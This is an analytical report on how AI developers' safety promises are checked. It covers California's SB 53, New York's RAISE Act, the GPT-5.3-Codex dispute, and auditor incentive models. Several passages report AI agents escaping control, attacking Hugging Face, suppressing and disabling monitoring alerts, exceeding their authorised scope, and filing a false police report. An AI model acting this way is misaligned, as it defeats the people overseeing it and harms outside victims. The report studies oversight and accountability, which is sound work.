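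An auditor needs a record of every run to find out how many tests a developer left out of its report, because re-running the published test doesn't reveal the others. If a developer omits 10 of 100 runs and the auditor compares 20 randomly chosen runs with the report, there is a 90% chance of finding at least one omission. This works only if the record is complete. Arena already has a complete record for its own leaderboard, because it hosts the tests. For tests inside a company, the developer keeps the records, so the auditor would need software that logs each run automatically and that the developer can't edit.

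Unannounced tests guard against a developer preparing a special version for the auditor. Singh and colleagues note that nothing guarantees that the version on the leaderboard is the one the public can use. Once a model is on sale, an auditor can buy access like any other customer and test it without warning. Before release, an auditor without standing access has to ask the developer for it, which gives the developer notice of the test.

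## AI release and internal use decisions

After testing a model, a developer must decide whether to release it and whether its staff may use it in the meantime. A release is highly visible because customers can try the model the same day, but outsiders may never learn that internal use has begun.

### Comparing a promise with a release

Most rules in a safety framework require the developer to apply certain safeguards before releasing a model if tests show that it has a certain dangerous ability. When the developer releases the model, it publishes a system card describing the test results and the safeguards, which readers can compare with the framework. If the card reports the ability but not the safeguards, readers can see without an inspection that the developer appears to have broken its own rule.

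The comparison can reveal skipped safeguards only if the developer reports that the model has the ability. If a developer skipped the safeguards and reported that the model fell below the threshold, its two documents would match. Readers who object to every mismatch therefore give developers a reason to apply the safeguards, but also to test less thoroughly or to word the framework so loosely that no release could contradict it.

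California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), places its main duties on covered developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The law requires them to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company recognises a dangerous model, what it does about one, how it uses outside assessors and how it manages the risks of internal use. With each new model, these developers must also publish, in a system card if they choose, summaries of their risk assessments and the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework.

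A California State Assembly committee analysis called the bill a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency for accountability. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of the bill's wording but is stricter in a few places.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Published | Safety framework, report with each release | The same |
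| Sent only to an authority | Incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk assessments | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that it happened |
| Timing of internal-use summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or another schedule the regulator agrees to |
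| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General |

Both states let developers redact trade secrets and security details. A developer that does so must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why. It must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator can later find out what was withheld from the public.

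The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, gives the regulator more information than the public. Signatories whose models could pose systemic risk send the AI Office their framework and a report on each such model. They must publish summaries only where, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce those risks. The AI Office could therefore spot a mismatch that nobody else can see, in which case only it could respond.

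### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Fortune (2026) reported that day that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity in its framework. However, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* said the company was treating the model as High without definitive evidence that it had reached the threshold.

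Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that within five days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore the law. The framework calls for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place.

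OpenAI replied that the safeguards were required only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long stretches. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, answered that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

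OpenAI's reply shifted the dispute from two public documents to whether the model had long-range autonomy, which was not publicly visible. OpenAI assessed this through its own tests and the judgement of its staff, including its Safety Advisory Group. It acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure the ability and relied on tests that it thought could stand in for one. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, but outsiders could not settle the question either way.

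OpenAI may have read its framework correctly, but it published its clarification in the report that came out with the model, so nobody could object before the release. The Midas Project argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them first.

California's Attorney General is the only official who can seek a penalty under SB 53, and his office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty appears to have followed the release. Neither the public nor a developer deciding how closely to follow its own framework can tell whether the office examined the complaint and rejected it, is still examining it, or never looked at it.

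The case is weak evidence about how the state would treat a clear breach, because it was debatable whether this was one. It does show that detection can take little effort when the documents are public, since a small nonprofit found the apparent mismatch within days and obtained an explanation from OpenAI.

### Vague wording and small fines

In the basic inspection game, a visible violation is no longer worthwhile once the chance of a response exceeds 20%. Suppose the Attorney General would act on 30% of clear breaches, which is enough to deter them. If vague wording gives the developer a 50% chance of successfully disputing a breach, the chance of an effective response falls to 15%, and the breach becomes worthwhile again. Developers write their own frameworks, so they can choose wording that gives them this advantage.

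SB 53 limits it slightly. A developer that makes a false statement about its compliance escapes a penalty if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but the duty to comply with the framework has no such exception. A developer that honestly misread its own rules could therefore still owe a penalty for breaking them.

The penalty's size is a larger weakness. Suppose a developer earns an extra $10 million by releasing a model before a required safeguard is ready. Even a certain fine of $1 million would not deter it, and neither would New York's $3 million for a repeat violation. New York's legislature originally set the maximums at $10 million and $30 million but cut them to bring the law closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A $30 million fine would have deterred this developer if the chance of paying it exceeded one in three.

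Customers could make up the difference. If a developer that broke the rules also lost $40 million in business, it would lose $41 million in total, and a 25% chance of an official finding would be enough to deter it. Almost all of the deterrence would then come from customers, as it did when the flavouring manufacturer lost Starbucks, and the fine would matter mainly because it showed that a court had confirmed the breach.

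### A standard that can move

A developer can also avoid breaking its framework by changing it. Both state laws allow this if the developer publishes any materially changed version, with the reasons for the change, within 30 days.

The law's wording seems to allow a developer to change its framework on 1 March, release a model on 10 March and publish the new framework on 31 March. For the three weeks after the release, readers would be comparing the model with an outdated framework. The release report has to describe the steps the company took under its framework, which might reveal the change, but the law requires only a summary.

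The most prominent change so far was fully public. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The case for the change is that a pause by one company may not make anyone safer. If a rival is close behind, it takes the lead, and the most advanced models come from a company that never promised to pause. The case against it is that every company in a close race can reason this way, so none of them pauses. The new exception also applies in close races, when companies are most tempted to skimp on safeguards.

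The change also makes the promise harder to check. An outsider enforcing the old pledge had to know whether Anthropic's safeguards were adequate. Under the new policy, the outsider also needs to know how far ahead Anthropic is, which depends on models its rivals have not released.

SB 53 does little to prevent a company from lowering its own standard. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said the law requires companies to adopt a voluntary plan of their choice, communicate honestly about it and not violate it. The law may encourage modest plans, because a company can be fined for breaking an ambitious promise but not for making a weak one. When a company changes its plan, its published reasons are useful mainly to people who can respond without relying on SB 53, such as customers, employees and legislators.

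### What happens inside the company

SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party. A developer whose own staff use a new model for six months therefore doesn't have to publish a report on it during that time. The developer's public framework must describe how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the people and systems overseeing it. Outsiders can't compare that description with what the company does.

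Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law keeps these summaries out of public records. It requires the Office to review reports of critical safety incidents, but not the summaries. Only the Attorney General can sue, and although the law expressly allows the Office to pass incident reports to other agencies, that provision does not mention the summaries.

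New York handles this better. Its new office within the Department of Financial Services may share the summaries with other agencies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. Large developers pay the office's running costs, so its budget need not depend on how many violations it finds. This helps keep an auditor at work when most checks find nothing. But neither law provides for inspectors to visit a developer and compare the summary with what its staff are doing.

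The best check may be the company's own staff. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the authorities that the company has broken the law or created a specific and substantial danger, and reasonably believe it. Suppose 30 such employees know that their company is using a model without the safeguards in its framework. If each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 3%. If legal protection raises each person's chance to one in a hundred, the chance of a report rises to 26%, which is enough for deterrence in the basic game. But a tenfold increase is a lot to expect from a statute, and this protection doesn't cover an engineer who uses the model but has no responsibility for its risks.

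Unless a company is required to disclose its decisions about releasing a model or using it internally, the public depends on what the company chooses to disclose. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused internal use of a model after incidents and then resumed it. Outsiders who disagreed with either decision heard about it too late to object.

### When an accident brings internal conduct into view

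The break-in at Hugging Face that month exposed far more. By 25 July critics were comparing the episode with OpenAI's framework, as they had with GPT-5.3-Codex. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the internally deployed model appeared to meet the framework's criteria for "Critical" cybersecurity ability, a level that calls for further safeguards before development can continue. The documents were already public, but until the attack outsiders could not have known there was anything to compare with them.

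This time the state acted, and Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. He then served OpenAI with a subpoena, which the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) described as part of a broader inquiry into incidents involving the company's models. He sued on 16 November, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack.

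The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's conduct did not match its promises. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested experimental models in secure environments under constant oversight. According to the complaint, it broke its own internal policies, ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. The complaint also states that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

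Even a subpoena may not make hidden conduct visible. California accuses OpenAI of responding to its subpoena with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Before the suit, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that the company looked forward to providing information (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). After the suit, he said that the state was singling out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. He also said that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

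A developer watching both cases could reasonably conclude that it risks more from an accident than from a mismatch between its framework and its system card. But the two cases are not enough to conclude that the state acts on accidents and ignores documents, because the attack had a victim and OpenAI admitted that it happened, whereas the February complaint depended on a disputed phrase.

California's suit against OpenAI makes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. With two named defendants, the total could be $400,000 if the court counts 80 incidents as violations, or $5 billion if it counts a million misled users. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices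 and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could matter more than the fines.

The Unfair Competition Law also gives other parties a way to act. Private groups can't collect SB 53's penalties, and New York's law rules out private suits over violations. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same month as the Attorney General. They cite incidents such as an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. If courts accept such suits, a developer will have to consider that any of several parties might respond, even if the Attorney General does nothing.

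### Incidents that nobody has to report

The state may have needed a subpoena to learn of those 80 incidents, because SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines that risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Otherwise, the model has to deceive its developer to defeat the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An agent that breaks into another company's computers without injuring anyone may not qualify.

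Another difficulty is that California's 15-day deadline starts only when the developer discovers an incident, so incidents it misses go unreported. Suppose two developers each have 80 reportable incidents. One notices 90% of them and reports 72, while the other notices 30% and reports 24. Judged by these reports, the second developer appears three times as safe, and it has also spent less on monitoring. New York's deadline can begin once a company knows enough to believe that an incident happened, so the company can't delay the deadline by putting off a formal conclusion, but the deadline still doesn't start for incidents the company never notices.

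Developers may miss more problems with internal use as models improve. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI disclosed in early October that internally deployed agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A company in that position could send the state an inaccurate summary of its internal use in good faith. An auditor who relied on the company's logs would make the same mistake, so checking internal use requires at least some records that the models can't alter.

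### The release that didn't happen

A decision to hold a model back can also be public while the reasons for it stay hidden. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

"Not reliably" could mean that the model overstepped once in a thousand runs and OpenAI was being careful, or that it overstepped in one run out of three and OpenAI had little choice. How much to trust the company's judgement and worry about its models depends heavily on which is true. A developer could also shelve a model because it costs too much to run, then claim safety as the reason and gain some credit for it.

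SB 53 doesn't help here, because developers must publish a report, including a summary of the model's tests, only when they release a model. If a model does so badly on its tests that the developer shelves it, the law requires no public summary, although those results may be the ones that other developers and regulators most need. Shelving a release also doesn't stop the developer from using the model internally.

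OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use in November. A reader would need results from the same test on both models to judge whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

### Which arrangement fits each decision

A release and its accompanying documents are public, so the arrangement for visible actions suits them. Regulators don't need inspectors to find a mismatch, because watchdog groups will look for one at their own expense. Regulators could do more by making a response likely and costly to the developer, for example by requiring developers to settle what a framework means before a release and by setting fines higher than what a breach can earn. Outsiders can't see whether the test results in a system card are accurate, so someone has to be able to repeat the tests.

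When a developer rewrites its framework, the change is visible but isn't a violation, so an authority can respond only if a law sets minimum requirements for frameworks. A shelved release is also visible, but outsiders have only the developer's word for why it was shelved. Developers could send the failed tests to a regulator in confidence, which would let the regulator check the reason without revealing the details to rivals.

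Internal use is hidden, but its outcomes are sometimes visible. Suppose a breach has a 10% chance of causing an accident that exposes it and a separate 5% chance of being reported by an employee. The combined chance of exposure is 14.5%, below the 20% needed for deterrence. An inspector who finds a breach at every check would have to check only about 6.5% of the time to raise this to 20%, or 13% if each check finds half of the breaches. This modest amount of checking would be better than waiting for the next accident, because an accident also harms whoever the agents attack.

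## Outside auditors of AI companies

An outside auditor can check an AI company while it trains and uses its models (concurrent monitoring) or investigate its conduct after an accident or a report (an after-the-fact audit). OpenAI has allowed some of each. In the summer of 2026 it let three outside researchers study how its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and in November it agreed to let four organisations examine its models and safeguards from inside the company.

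### Checking before or after the outcome is known

An auditor who waits for the outcome before deciding whether to check has more information. *Timing of Verification Procedures* (Strausz, 2005) shows that this extra information can leave the auditor worse off. In the paper's model, the auditor is also the employer who hires a worker for a project.

Suppose a successful project is worth 10 to the employer and a failed one is worth nothing. A worker who makes an effort always succeeds, but bears a cost of 2. A worker who shirks succeeds 10% of the time. A check costs the employer 1 and always exposes shirking. The employer can't prove in court how the project turned out, so the contract pays the worker a fixed amount, or nothing if a check exposes shirking.

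Under concurrent monitoring, the employer decides whether to check before knowing the outcome, and the best contract pays the worker 3. Shirking saves the worker 2 but loses the pay of 3 if the employer checks, so the worker is indifferent when the chance of a check is two-thirds. A check saves the employer 3 if the worker is shirking, so it just covers its cost of 1 when the worker shirks a third of the time. At these equilibrium rates, the project brings in 7 on average, of which 2.33 goes to pay and 0.67 to checks, leaving the employer 4.

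If the contract paid only 2, the employer would have to check every time, the worker would work half the time, and the employer would keep 3.5. If it paid 4, the worker would work three-quarters of the time and the employer would keep 3.75.

If the employer instead sees the outcome before deciding whether to check, it checks every failure, because only a shirker can fail and catching one saves the pay. A shirker loses the pay 90% of the time, so pay of 2.22 is enough to make the effort worthwhile. The worker always works, no project fails, and the employer keeps 7.78 without paying for a check. The employer doesn't need to commit to checking in advance, because it would want to check after a failure anyway.

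This works well because shirkers nearly always fail. Suppose instead that the project is worth 45 and a shirker succeeds 80% of the time. Effort still adds 9 to the project's average value, so the best monitoring contract is the same as before, and the employer keeps 39. If the employer checks only failures, it now catches a shirker one time in five, so it has to raise the pay to 10 and keeps 35. It would do better to pay nothing, let the worker shirk, and keep 36.

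The employer could check successes too, but a success gives it less reason to check. Under the monitoring contract, the chance that the worker shirked is one in three overall but 29% after a success, so a check that costs 1 saves only 0.86 on average. To make checking successes worthwhile, the employer has to offer higher pay and tolerate more shirking. The best it can then do is 38.7, slightly worse than 39, even though it has more information.

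An employer that could commit to a checking rate would never lose by waiting to see the outcome before checking, because it could promise to ignore the outcome. Strausz regards monitoring as a substitute for that promise, since an employer that decides whether to check before the outcome is known can't be influenced by it.

Limits on pay can also make monitoring the better choice. When shirkers succeed only 10% of the time, checking failures deters shirking only if the employer can pay at least 2.22. An employer who can't pay that much does better by monitoring. For an AI developer, the equivalent of this pay is what it loses when an auditor catches it, which may be little where fines are small.

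In a later model, checks can be mistaken and even a hard-working agent can have bad results. The second assumption makes it closer to AI development than Strausz's model, because a careful developer can also have an accident. If the principal can commit in advance, it still prefers to wait for the outcome before checking. If it can't, monitoring is strictly better once the gains from hard work are large enough, whereas in Strausz's model large gains favour the after-the-fact audit.

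AI development probably also resembles the case in which shirkers usually succeed. A developer that skips a safeguard may train and use many models before anything visible goes wrong. An auditor who waits for accidents would miss most of the carelessness, and each month without an accident would make it harder to justify paying for a check.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face was a visible failure, so there was a strong motive to investigate, and the main constraint was time. OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research work in its offices. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had two days at first, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. METR then published a report based on the material OpenAI had let it see.

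The researchers had far more material than three people could read. They wrote that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", which they considered much less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details.

Suppose 20 of 100,000 records show something important, and three researchers can each read 500 records a day. In six days they read 9% of the records. They have an 85% chance of finding at least one of the 20, but on average they find about two. A short review can therefore establish that something went wrong much more easily than it can establish the extent of the problem. AI agents can read the rest, but then the result depends on how well they recognise the important records.

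The review still gave outsiders an account of the attack that did not come only from OpenAI. But it took place because OpenAI agreed to it, when the victim already knew about the attack. If an incident stays inside the company, nobody outside can ask for a review.

### The September pledges and the dismissals

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators such as METR assess his company from within. They would check whether Anthropic was keeping its safety commitments and whether its models behaved as intended, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that day that his company would do the same.

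Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The dispute over their dismissals is relevant to outside audits because it is partly about what employees may tell an auditor.

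Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said the company told him it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. He said it gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR had been his job. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking and denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Both called the stated grounds a pretext, and Korbak believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

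OpenAI said an internal investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the company's statement, which refers to a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter" that the three researchers had published. The company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It did not describe the breach, because it generally keeps employment matters private.

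Outsiders cannot check either account. The researchers know what OpenAI told them but may not know everything its investigation found, and OpenAI has published its conclusion without the evidence. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, observes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, and attributes this to OpenAI's track record. Their opinion reflects the company's reputation but is not evidence of what happened.

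The dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to auditors even if OpenAI's account is true. Staff know that three colleagues who dealt with outside safety groups lost their jobs, but not exactly what they did wrong, so a cautious employee may avoid permitted conversations as well as forbidden ones. Suppose ten employees know about a problem and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of mentioning it to an auditor. The auditor hears about it 65% of the time. If each person's chance falls to one in fifty, that drops to 18%, which is below the 20% needed for deterrence in the basic inspection game.

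OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing rules on what staff may tell an auditor, or by letting an independent reviewer read the investigation's findings in confidence. The three researchers had also feared that the company would use their dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI did sign with METR and three other organisations in November, although METR's terms were narrower than it had proposed.

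### Evaluators inside the company

OpenAI announced the four agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines details from Mother Jones and from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Organisation | What it examines | Known terms of access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Four months; selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data and records of flagged behaviour; OpenAI can withhold information and chooses which staff it may interview |
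| Goodfire | Models during training, to find and correct unwanted behaviour | "Deep access", without further definition |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Access to be agreed, with a narrower scope than METR proposed in October |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of its models' alignment | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance |

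METR and Goodfire come closest to concurrent monitoring, because they will study training while it is under way. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so it is partly a consultant. Transluce will look for gaps in tests that OpenAI designed, which bears on whether readers can trust the scores.

Depending on the assessment, the organisations can use some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems. This is much more than a customer can see. OpenAI also published protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and releasing results.

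Critics compared these terms with Altman's promise of "employee-level" access. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

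Assessors are more likely to learn of a problem if they choose the interviewees themselves. Suppose ten of 200 relevant employees know about a problem and the assessors can interview 20. If the assessors choose the 20 at random, there is a 66% chance that at least one of them knows, but the chance is zero if OpenAI chooses them and wants to hide the problem. An approved list has one advantage after the October dismissals, which is that people on it know they are allowed to talk. OpenAI could keep that advantage without a list by giving every employee the same written permission.

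Mother Jones concluded that the assessments are not truly independent because OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it isn't neutral, but its description of the terms largely matches NPR's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged the programme valuable and the assessors credible, but said it fell short of Altman's commitment. He also noted that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord on AI without mentioning Altman's pledge.

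The restrictions limit what the assessors can infer if they find nothing. If Apollo finds no sign that the selected models work against their developers, readers will learn something about those models, but little about the ones OpenAI did not select. A public list of everything OpenAI withheld, with the reason for each refusal, would help readers judge how much such a result shows without revealing the secrets.

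### Paying for catches or for vigilance

Access helps little if the auditor has no incentive to use it well. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) compares two ways for a government to pay private auditors of AI companies. Under a "bounty incentive", the auditor earns money for each unsafe company it catches. Under a "vigilant incentive", the government always pays the auditor but takes the money back if it discovers that the auditor missed an unsafe company.

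The model is based on Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's 2019 proposal for "regulatory markets". The government sets safety targets and licenses private regulators, and each AI company must hire one. The companies are in a race, and skipping safety work makes them faster but risks a disaster.

An auditor first decides whether to invest in good tools and staff. In the main example, investing costs 1 and gives the auditor a 60% chance of detecting an unsafe company, while an auditor that doesn't invest detects nothing. The companies see this choice before they decide how to behave. The payment is 1.2 under both schemes, and the table shows what the auditor has left after its costs.

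| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, good auditor | Bounty, lax auditor | Vigilant payment, good auditor | Vigilant payment, lax auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row matters most because it covers the case where a good auditor changes what companies do. With a bounty, the good auditor deters every violation, so it catches nobody and loses its investment. A larger bounty wouldn't help, because there would still be no violations to catch. With the vigilant payment, the good auditor keeps 0.2, while the lax one has to return its payment because it missed unsafe companies.

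In the basic inspection game, giving the auditor a larger reward for catching violations makes them less common. The inspected party can't see whether the auditor is about to check, so some violations always remain to be caught. In this model, companies see how good the auditor is and adjust their behavior. That assumption fits embedded assessments fairly well, because a company that negotiates an assessor's access knows roughly what the assessor can detect.

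Bova and colleagues then simulated 50 auditors and 50 companies that tend to copy their more successful peers. Bounties had almost no effect because auditors learned not to invest, so companies behaved as they would have without auditors. Vigilant payments led many auditors to invest where it matters most, in cases where racing makes companies unsafe but society would be better off if they were careful.

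Some auditors still became complacent. If companies get used to being safe whatever the auditor does, a lax auditor keeps the whole 1.2, while a good one keeps only 0.2. Auditors then stop investing, and unsafe behaviour can return. A government regulator that always audited well would prevent this, but in the simulations it also slowed companies down when the risk was too low to justify it. Private auditors slowed companies less in these cases because they stopped investing when good auditing did not change companies' behaviour.

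The vigilant scheme depends on someone discovering what the auditor missed, and the model assumes that the government always does. Suppose the government discovers only a quarter of the misses. A lax auditor facing unsafe companies then keeps the payment three times in four and earns 0.9 on average, compared with 0.2 for a good auditor. The payment would have to exceed 4 to make good auditing worthwhile. The government therefore needs its own capacity to examine AI companies, or a way to repeat some of the auditors' work, as the backchecks did in Gujarat.

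Bova and colleagues describe their evidence as tentative and list other difficulties. Auditors may not want to join a scheme in which one missed violation could bankrupt them. They could also collude with the companies they audit. Bounties could tempt auditors to exaggerate or invent violations. A reputation system that ranked auditors by the number of violations they exposed would have much the same effect as a cash bounty.

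### What each level of audit can reveal

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors of AI companies state how much confidence each audit can support. They define four "AI Assurance Levels", which differ mainly in how much the auditor sees and how much it has to trust what the company says.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What it can find | What it can miss |
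|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Several versions of one system, tested from outside with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Parts of a system's internals; samples of training logs; records of computation, incidents and decisions; staff from several departments | Careless practices; selective reporting of test results; policies that staff don't follow in the areas examined | Problems in areas it did not sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
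| 3, high | All models and training data; relevant internal messages; any decision it wants to examine, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sabotaged monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties |
| 4, very high | Tamper-evident records and the hardware itself, with unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

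Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, that level 2 might cost $1 million or more, and that the higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. A level 1 audit typically takes a few weeks, and level 2 takes months. Even the highest figure is small compared with the largest training runs, which cost on the order of a billion dollars, so companies' main objection is more likely to be giving auditors access than the price.

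They recommend level 1 as a starting point for all developers of the most capable models, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Writing in January 2026, they thought level 2 could be ready by the middle of that year. They considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, and possible in 2027 only if companies and governments invested heavily.

Repeating a shallow audit can't always make up for its lack of depth. A level 1 audit has almost no chance of finding a system that the company conceals, so a company could pass one every month and still have a secret system. The audit would do more to discourage carelessness, because a careless company hasn't taken steps to hide its mistakes.

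OpenAI's arrangements don't match any single level. METR's researchers spent six days on site, less time than a typical level 1 audit takes, but they saw internal records that many such audits would not include. Apollo's four months and its access to training data resemble level 2, but a level 2 auditor interviews staff from several parts of the company, and Apollo can interview only staff OpenAI selects. None of the November assessments is close to level 3, where the auditor could examine any decision and read relevant internal messages.

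Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that do this kind of assessment, including Apollo, METR and Transluce. They know what auditors need, but their organisations would also benefit from more demand for audits. That interest makes their account of what each level of audit can miss more persuasive, because they are describing the limits of their own work.

### Who chooses, pays and penalises the auditor

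The White House accord on AI, which Donald Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, includes a commitment to outside audits. OpenAI says it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The Associated Press reported that the accord also covers internal controls and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that picked a lenient auditor, or none, would face no legal penalty under it.

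A company that can choose its auditor can look for a lenient one. Suppose four auditors each have an independent 25% chance of passing an unsafe system. If one is assigned at random, the system passes 25% of the time. If the company can try all four in private and publish only the best result, it passes 68% of the time. Auditors also learn that leniency brings business, as they did in Gujarat before the reform.

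The case for private auditors is that governments may lack the staff and speed to keep up with AI companies. Competing auditors have a reason to develop cheaper and better tests, and a government can license several of them instead of relying on one agency. Bova and colleagues add that a market can stop investing in audits that do no good, whereas an agency may keep running them.

Credit-rating agencies show how a market for outside auditors can fail. Before the financial crisis of 2007–8, the banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and many of the securities with top ratings later collapsed. Bova and colleagues compare those agencies with AI auditors that stop improving their methods and miss new risks. They also expect AI companies to pay more to auditors likely to judge them favourably, so competition among auditors could reward leniency as well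 as skill.

Licensing alone doesn't solve this problem, because an auditor can keep its licence and still depend on the company for its income. Brundage and colleagues propose several further safeguards:

- auditors disclose their financial ties to the companies they audit;
- standard terms stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor;
- people wait for a period before moving between a company and its auditor, in either direction;
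- at level 3 and above, someone other than the audited company pays.

They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. That board's record is mixed, but a similar one for AI would be a body outside the company that can discover a missed violation and penalize the auditor for it. Vigilant payments need such a body, which the accord lacks.

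The oversight body could also assign and pay the auditors centrally, as in the Gujarat reform. The companies would still control their offices, records and staff, so the rules would have to give auditors a right of access that doesn't depend on the company's consent.
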